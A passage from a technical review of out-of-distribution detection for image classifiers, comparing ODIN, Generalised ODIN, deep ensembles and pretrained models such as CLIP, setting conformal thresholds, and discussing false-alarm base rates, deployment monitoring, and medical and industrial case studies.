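4. Select the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and further percentiles up to the 100th. Level 0 has the easiest classes, level 5 is the median and level 10 has the hardest.

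This avoids a bias in ImageNet-O, which contains images chosen to fool a ResNet-50. All 524 other classifiers did better than ResNet-50 on that set. But the same approach means that two classifiers at level 10 are usually tested on different images, so their results compare how well each performs on its own worst cases.

With the softmax score, a classifier's accuracy was the best guide to its detection performance. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.6 and 0.73 for levels 0 to 8. It fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, so accuracy is a weaker guide when choosing between good networks. For those, detection performance correlated more strongly (0.54 to 0.77) with how well the softmax score separated correct from wrong predictions on familiar images.

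Changing the score had much less predictable effects. ODIN outperformed the softmax score for most networks but did worse for some. For ViT-L/32-384, a large ViT, it raised AUROC by 0.4% at difficulty level 0 and by 9% at level 10. For other networks, the benefit shrank as the difficulty rose. Using the maximum logit worsened detection for most networks but improved it by 10.6% for this ViT.

Galil and colleagues found that ViT-L/32-384 was the best network with every score they tried, but the best score varied by network. This is a good reason to choose the network first and then test several scores on it. They don't report how much of the variation in AUROC comes from each choice, so we can't conclude that the network always matters more than the score.

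Zhang and colleagues seem to disagree about ViTs, since they found no clear advantage over a ResNet-50. But they used the ViTs in torchvision, a standard software library, and Galil and colleagues also found that those were not among the good ones. How a network is trained evidently matters as much as its type. Detectors designed for one type of network can also fail on another, as ASH did when Zhang and colleagues moved it from a ResNet to transformers.

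Wrong labels could explain part of the near-chance performance at level 10. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 38.2% of a sample from these OOD images, such as orange trees with visible oranges. A classifier should be confident about such images, so the sorting procedure is likely to put them in the top levels. Other images are hard even though their labels are correct. For example, all the classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a species that differs mainly by one black line on the hindwing.

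### Detectors built on large pretrained models

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify images without labelled examples of the classes. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP converts the texts and the image into vectors. A simple detection score is the largest softmax probability computed from the cosines between the image vector and each text vector.

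s(x) = largest value over k of exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ)

Here v is the image vector, tₖ is the text vector for class k and τ is a fixed temperature. The formula is DeConf-C's softmax with a fixed scale, but the class vectors come from text instead of training images, so changing the list of known classes only requires new text.

CLIP is good at detecting images that are plainly unlike the known classes, but much less convincing on images that resemble them. Galil and colleagues found that the best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other networks and did best below difficulty level 6. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP did much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far-OOD images, but they found no clear result on near-OOD images. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP without further training could not compete with ImageNet classifiers.

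DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, gave more consistent results. Zhang and colleagues tested it with an existing linear layer that classifies ImageNet images from its features. With the softmax score or maximum logit, DINOv2 beat a fully supervised network of the same architecture in every OOD test and was also more accurate.

By 2026, versions of CLIP with prompt tuning had the highest scores on the older ImageNet test sets. Prompt tuning replaces hand-written words such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned from training images. Wizwand lists AUROCs for them of 98.5% on iNaturalist, 98.2% on SUN, 97.1% on Places and 96.3% on Textures. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports AUROCs between 84% and 90% for ODIN on a single DenseNet, using collections with the same names.

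The gap of about ten points suggests that ODIN on an ordinary classifier is no longer competitive on these tests, but its exact size means little because the list doesn't give the known classes for each result. The 97.1% figure for Places is also suspicious. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes were known, a detector that scored every known object in Huang and Li's scenes like an ordinary ImageNet photograph could reach only about 70%. The higher figure therefore suggests an easier set of known classes, different images, or credit for rejecting known objects.

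The three methods can be used with pretrained models instead of being replaced by them. ODIN can run on a ViT, a DeConf head can replace the last layer of a pretrained network, and several fine-tuned networks can form an ensemble. The OpenOOD figures for Generalised ODIN and ensembles come from ordinary ResNets, so they don't measure how much either method would improve a stronger pretrained model.

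### Whether the unfamiliar classes were in the pretraining data

A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes may already have been trained on labelled photographs of fur seals, even though its final classifier has no output for them. Fur seals are still a valid test if the task is to reject anything outside the 1,000 classes. But if the network was trained on them, the test can't show how the detector would respond to something absent from all the training data.

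The problem is worst for test sets made from ImageNet-21K, such as SSB-hard and Galil and colleagues' benchmark. A network pretrained on that collection may have trained on the test images with their correct labels. Galil and colleagues found that such pretraining improved detection, particularly at the easier levels, but the improvement could come from better general features or from earlier exposure to the OOD classes. The cause is even harder to determine for CLIP, because captions don't provide a complete list of the classes in its training data.

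Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between the benefit of ImageNet-21K pretraining for NINCO classes that occur in ImageNet-21K and the benefit for classes that don't. Seeing a class during pretraining also doesn't guarantee its detection. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K recognised 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, yet the best detector on a pretrained ViT accepted 98% of them as in-distribution. A model can evidently learn to separate fur seals from sea lions, but fine-tuning may discard that information or the detection score may fail to use it.

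This makes exposure a less likely explanation for the gains on NINCO, though it could still explain gains for other models or test sets. The comparison is easy to repeat wherever the pretraining labels are public.

### Whether confidence is evidence of familiarity

Better test sets and networks would not answer an objection from Li and colleagues. They argue that a classifier learns only what separates its training classes from each other, so it need not learn what separates them from everything else. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

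In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then shown dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7%. It is not especially hard for a neural network to learn to distinguish dogs from cats, but this network's training didn't require it.

The same problem appeared with four networks trained on all of ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from OOD images by their features. Even with OOD examples to learn from, it could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets. They go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. A linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, and some of the error on Textures must come from images that show ImageNet classes.

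They also kept only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from a particular OOD set, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped a ViT with ImageNet-OOD made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right directions requires knowing which outliers the detector will encounter.

The objection applies to all three methods. ODIN's perturbation adds information about the gradient, but the gradient comes from a network trained on the same classes. Generalised ODIN learns its scale from familiar images alone. The members of an ensemble learn the same task, and Abe and colleagues found that their disagreement added little to their average uncertainty on shifted images.

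Defenders can answer that confidence can be useful evidence of familiarity even if the two are not the same. If a detector flags 5% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is unfamiliar by ten. AUROCs well above 50% on clean test sets show that confidence often provides such evidence.

How strongly a flag suggests that an image is unfamiliar depends on the kind of unfamiliar images the detector faces. The best detector on NINCO flagged only 2% of Galápagos fur seals, compared with 5% of familiar images. If fur seals were the only possible outliers, a flagged image would be less likely to show one than an unflagged image. An average over many test sets can support a claim about outliers like those in the tests, but it can't guarantee how well the detector will work on future inputs.

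Another defence is that many systems only need to avoid wrong answers. If an ambiguous photograph of a cat has a low score, rejecting it counts as a mistake in an OOD test but may be sensible in use, because the classifier could easily have been wrong. This defence applies only to familiar images that score too low, not to the airplane that scores too high.

There is no obvious replacement either. Li and colleagues concluded that models that estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution have fundamental limitations of their own, even though they seem to address a question closer to the right one. Earlier work they cite found that such models can give OOD images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

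## Choosing a method and setting its threshold

The choice of method often depends on the limits of the system the detector has to run on, most importantly whether anyone can retrain the classifier. If a supplier owns the weights, or a regulator has approved the existing model, Generalised ODIN and deep ensembles are ruled out, leaving ODIN and other post-hoc scores.

### From constraints to a method

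ODIN's perturbation needs gradients at test time, but software for phones and cameras often supports only forward passes. With ε = 0, ODIN needs no gradients. It can also run on a service that returns every class probability but no logits, because the logarithm of pₖ is zₖ minus a constant that is the same for all classes. The top log-probability minus the mean log-probability therefore equals the top logit minus the mean logit. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0, both differences are 2.33. This calculation fails if the service returns only the top few classes or rounds small probabilities to zero.

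The choice then depends on the time available per input. A system that has time for only one forward pass can use the softmax score, ODIN without the perturbation, or Generalised ODIN without the perturbation. An ensemble of five networks needs five passes.

The expected kind of shift matters just as much. Generalised ODIN responded more to new styles than to new classes on DomainNet, so it suits a system that should reject sketches or images from an unknown camera, but not one that should accept them. Medical systems often need to reject images from unfamiliar equipment. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that detectors for medical images should be able to tell the training scanner's images from another scanner's, because small medical data sets make it hard to train a model that works on both. They tested 24 post-hoc methods on tissue slides, surgical video and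 brain scans, and found that rankings from natural photographs did not carry over. A short test on local data is therefore a better guide than a high rank in a general benchmark.

If the system also needs to be more accurate, an ensemble is the only one of the three methods that usually helps. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of research on signals from the body, recommends combining deep ensembles with calibration after training.

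| Method | Post-hoc? | Gradients at test time? | Passes per input | Effect on accuracy | Most promising use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Yes | No | 1 forward | None | The baseline to beat |
| ODIN, ε = 0 | Yes | No | 1 forward | None | A finished classifier and no outliers for tuning |
| ODIN with perturbation | Yes | Yes | 2 forward, 1 backward | None | A finished classifier and varied outliers for tuning |
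| Generalised ODIN | No | Only for the perturbation | 1 forward; 2 forward and 1 backward with the perturbation | Often a small loss | Changes of style and plainly different images |
| Ensemble of five | No | No | 5 forward | Usually a gain | New classes that resemble the old ones |

### What each method costs

Huang and Li took 3.1 minutes to process 60,000 images with the softmax score and 23.6 minutes with ODIN, or 3.1 and 23.6 milliseconds per image. If each member ran as fast as their single network, an ensemble of five would take 15.5 minutes on one machine, less than ODIN, and about three minutes on five machines in parallel.

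ODIN need not be that slow. Techapanurak and colleagues found that it took only 2.4 times as long as their own single-pass method. If Huang and Li used ε = 0, as Huang and colleagues did on the same kind of network, one forward pass would have given the same scores in about three minutes. Removing the backward pass from the code is worthwhile whenever tuning ends at ε = 0.

An ensemble of M networks also multiplies training computation and storage by M. Running the members in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The more efficient ensembles described earlier reduce some of this overhead. Even a full ensemble can be faster than other ways of measuring uncertainty, and in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), one had lower latency than a Bayesian alternative.

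Generalised ODIN requires one training run. At test time, the learned scale adds one output to the network, so computation hardly increases unless the detector also perturbs the input.

### Setting the threshold from familiar inputs

Setting a threshold requires familiar inputs that played no part in training or tuning, but no outliers. A network is usually more confident on its own training data, so a threshold based on those scores would reject too many new inputs. The following steps aim for a false-alarm rate α of 5%.

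1. Collect n = 999 familiar inputs from the system's real source of data.
2. Run the complete detector on them, including any perturbation, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate l = (n + 1) × α, rounded down, which is 50.
4. Flag any new input that scores below the 50th lowest score.

The 999 scores divide the number line into 1,000 gaps. The score of a new familiar input from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of them (ignoring ties). Fifty of the gaps lie below the 50th lowest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or 5%.

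That 5% is an average over all possible sets of 999 inputs. The true rate for one set follows a Beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l. The table gives the range that contains the true rate 90% of the time.

| Held-out familiar inputs | Threshold | Range of the true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5th lowest score | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 50th lowest score | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 500th lowest score | 4.6% to 5.4% |

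Setting the threshold with ten times as many examples makes the range of likely false-alarm rates about three times narrower. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula on images of street numbers from SVHN. They set 53 thresholds, each from a different 10,000 images, and measured the false-alarm rate of each on more than 520,000 others. The spread of the 53 rates closely matched the prediction.

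The examples counted in the formula must be independent. A thousand frames from ten videos may be worth little more than ten examples, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, recommend removing abnormal examples from the held-out data and recalculating the threshold until it stops changing. This works if a person confirms that each removed example is abnormal. If a program deletes everything beyond the threshold, each round removes another 5% of the data, most of it good, and the threshold keeps getting stricter.

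### What a conformal guarantee covers

The procedure above is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to guarantee an error rate without assuming anything about the model or the shape of the score distribution. It works equally well with ODIN, Generalised ODIN or an ensemble.

The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar inputs, not the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches. A detector that ignored the image and returned a random number would satisfy the guarantee, flagging 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones. Tests on outliers are needed to show that a detector does better than this.

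Even for false alarms, the basic guarantee holds only on average across researchers' data sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A researcher with an unlucky set can therefore get a higher false-alarm rate than intended. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below α with a chosen probability. With 999 examples, using the 41st lowest score instead of the 50th keeps the rate at or below 5% with a probability of at least 90%. With 99 examples, the threshold has to drop from the 5th lowest score to the 2nd, which will miss more unfamiliar inputs.

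The guarantee also no longer holds when the mix of familiar data changes. Suppose a detector flags 2% of infants' scans and 8% of adults'. On a held-out set with equal numbers of both, it flags 5%. In a hospital where 95% of the scans are of adults, it flags 7.7%, even though none of the scans are of a new kind.

### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar inputs are often rare, and their rarity affects how likely an alarm is to be correct more than the detector's quality does. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unfamiliar, and its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The table compares an FPR95 of 73%, ODIN's average in Huang and Li's ImageNet tests, with the 4.3% that Liang and colleagues reported for one CIFAR-10 test.

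| | FPR95 of 73% | FPR95 of 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Unfamiliar inputs flagged | 27 | 96 |
| Total alarms | 522 | 591 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 5.2% | 16.2% |
| Unfamiliar inputs accepted | 73 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar share of accepted inputs | 0.77% | 0.04% |

Most alarms are false in both cases. Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar input would hardly improve on this, because only 100 of its 595 alarms (17%) would be correct. The better detector's main benefit is that only about 1 in 2,400 of the inputs it accepts is unfamiliar, compared with 1 in 130 for the weaker one.

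Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves 99 false alarms. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, the better detector catches about 85 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, and nearly half of its alarms are correct. The weaker one catches about ten, and 91% of its alarms are still false. A strict threshold therefore suits only a strong detector. The 95% in FPR95 is a convention for comparing detectors, and a working system can use a different value.

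Someone who reviews inputs in batches can instead limit the share of alarms that are false to a chosen level q. Each input's p-value is (1 + r)/(n + 1), where r is how many of the n held-out scores are at or below the input's own score. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most q × k/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the share of alarms that are false at or below q on average.

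The procedure needs many held-out examples when outliers are rare. For m = 10,000 and q = 10%, flagging 100 inputs requires the 100th smallest p-value to be at most 0.001. With 999 held-out examples, no p-value can be lower than 0.001, so the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none. With more held-out examples, it can flag fewer than 100.

### How failure shows in use

The easiest sign to watch is a change in the alarm rate compared with the system's own early record. With 10,000 familiar inputs a day and a true false-alarm rate of 5%, the daily count varies around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. A steady 600 from the first day may only mean that the threshold was set using an unlucky sample, but a rise from 500 to 600 after several stable weeks means something has changed.

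*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) treats a high alarm rate as evidence that the detector no longer suits its input and may need retraining. The alarm rate was often higher on recordings from outside the training benchmark. The paper also warns that test recordings from the same benchmark can differ from the training recordings, so a rise in alarms doesn't always mean the source has changed.

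Combining many inputs into one test for drift can also cause too many false alarms, because all their p-values depend on the same held-out examples. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. With a large batch three times the size of the held-out set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

A stable alarm rate is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, especially if the detector is weak. If the share of unfamiliar inputs doubles from 1% to 2%, the detector with an FPR95 of 73% goes from 522 alarms to 544, a change too small to distinguish from normal daily variation. The detector with an FPR95 of 4.3% goes from 591 to 681, which is easy to see. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for falling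 accuracy. Testing for falling accuracy requires correct labels, which often arrive late or never.

False alarms may also concentrate in one familiar class. With ten equally common classes, a false-alarm rate of 1% in nine of them and 41% in the tenth still averages 5%. Counting alarms by predicted class reveals this, though some of the alarms may be genuine outliers that resemble that class. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class can even out the rates, but at α = 5% this requires at least 19 held-out examples per class, and hundreds are needed to set the rate precisely.

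The same check is worthwhile for groups of people. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, found that detectors flagged unfamiliar images of darker skin more readily than those of lighter skin, probably because the training data contained few images of darker skin. If familiar images of darker skin also score lower, patients with darker skin will get more false alarms.

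The most direct check is to add known outliers to the input and count how many the detector flags. If it used to catch 80% of them and now catches none, something is broken, even if the overall alarm rate looks normal. The test outliers should vary in appearance. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 82% for ink marks that looked like the part of the image the classifier relied on, but 56% for ink marks that did not. For ODIN the two figures were 68% and 66%. Plain black frames are easy to add and worth including, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found a detector that accepted all of them.

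None of this tests resistance to an attacker, who can search for inputs that the detector accepts. Sergin and colleagues note that deliberately crafted inputs have defeated some anomaly detectors. Good results on natural outliers, such as photographs of new classes, are no evidence of safety against crafted inputs, so a system that may face attackers needs separate tests and other defences.

### Liver scans and steel defects

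Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested detectors on a model already in clinical use that outlines the liver in CT scans. Three readers judged its outlines on 400 scans from the home institution and 100 from elsewhere. By majority vote, they counted 13 of the home institution's outlines and 5 of the others as failures. The detectors had to find these failures, a task related to OOD detection but not identical to it.

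The ensemble consisted of five networks from cross-validation, each trained on a different four-fifths of the data. The model already ran all five for every scan, so the uncertainty score required almost no extra computation. Bennett and colleagues also introduced a score for how closely the members' outlines agree, measured as the share of surface points within 2 millimetres of each other.

| Score | Failures caught, home | False-alarm rate, home | Failures caught, elsewhere | False-alarm rate, elsewhere |
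|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Temperature scaling | 2 of 13 | 4% | 1 of 5 | 17% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Agreement of outlines | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |

Only 3% of the home scans were failures, so the base rate has the same effect here as in the invented example. The ensemble's uncertainty score raised about 153 alarms and found ten of the 13 failures, while the agreement score raised about 59 and found all 13. Both raised more false alarms on scans from elsewhere, which shows that a threshold set at one hospital can work poorly at another.

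The catch rates are uncertain because there were so few failures. The 95% interval for the ensemble's 77% catch rate at home runs from 50% to 100%. Bennett and colleagues set their thresholds using 52 known failures from another 400 scans, which a new system would not have. They warn that updating the model may mean collecting failures and setting the thresholds again.

ODIN did less well in dermatology. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on close-up skin images taken with a dermatoscope and used photographs from ordinary cameras and phones as outliers. ODIN's AUROC was 74.5%, compared with 74.4% for the softmax score. They had tuned ODIN on a different kind of outlier, unknown diseases, which gave T = 10 and ε = 0. Looking for unusual activity in the network's inner layers, after a different perturbation, raised AUROC to 91.0%.

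For an industrial test, Sergin and colleagues used 3,732 image patches of possible defects in hot-rolled steel. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on all but one type of defect and measured how well it flagged the missing type. The softmax score's AUROC was above 90% for one type, around 80% for two and about 70% for a fourth. ODIN, with T fixed at 1,000 and ε at 0.0012, did better for every type except the fourth, which had only 18 examples. Training the classifier with labels that reflected the hierarchy of defect types improved both scores, but this requires retraining, so ODIN used this way is no longer post-hoc.
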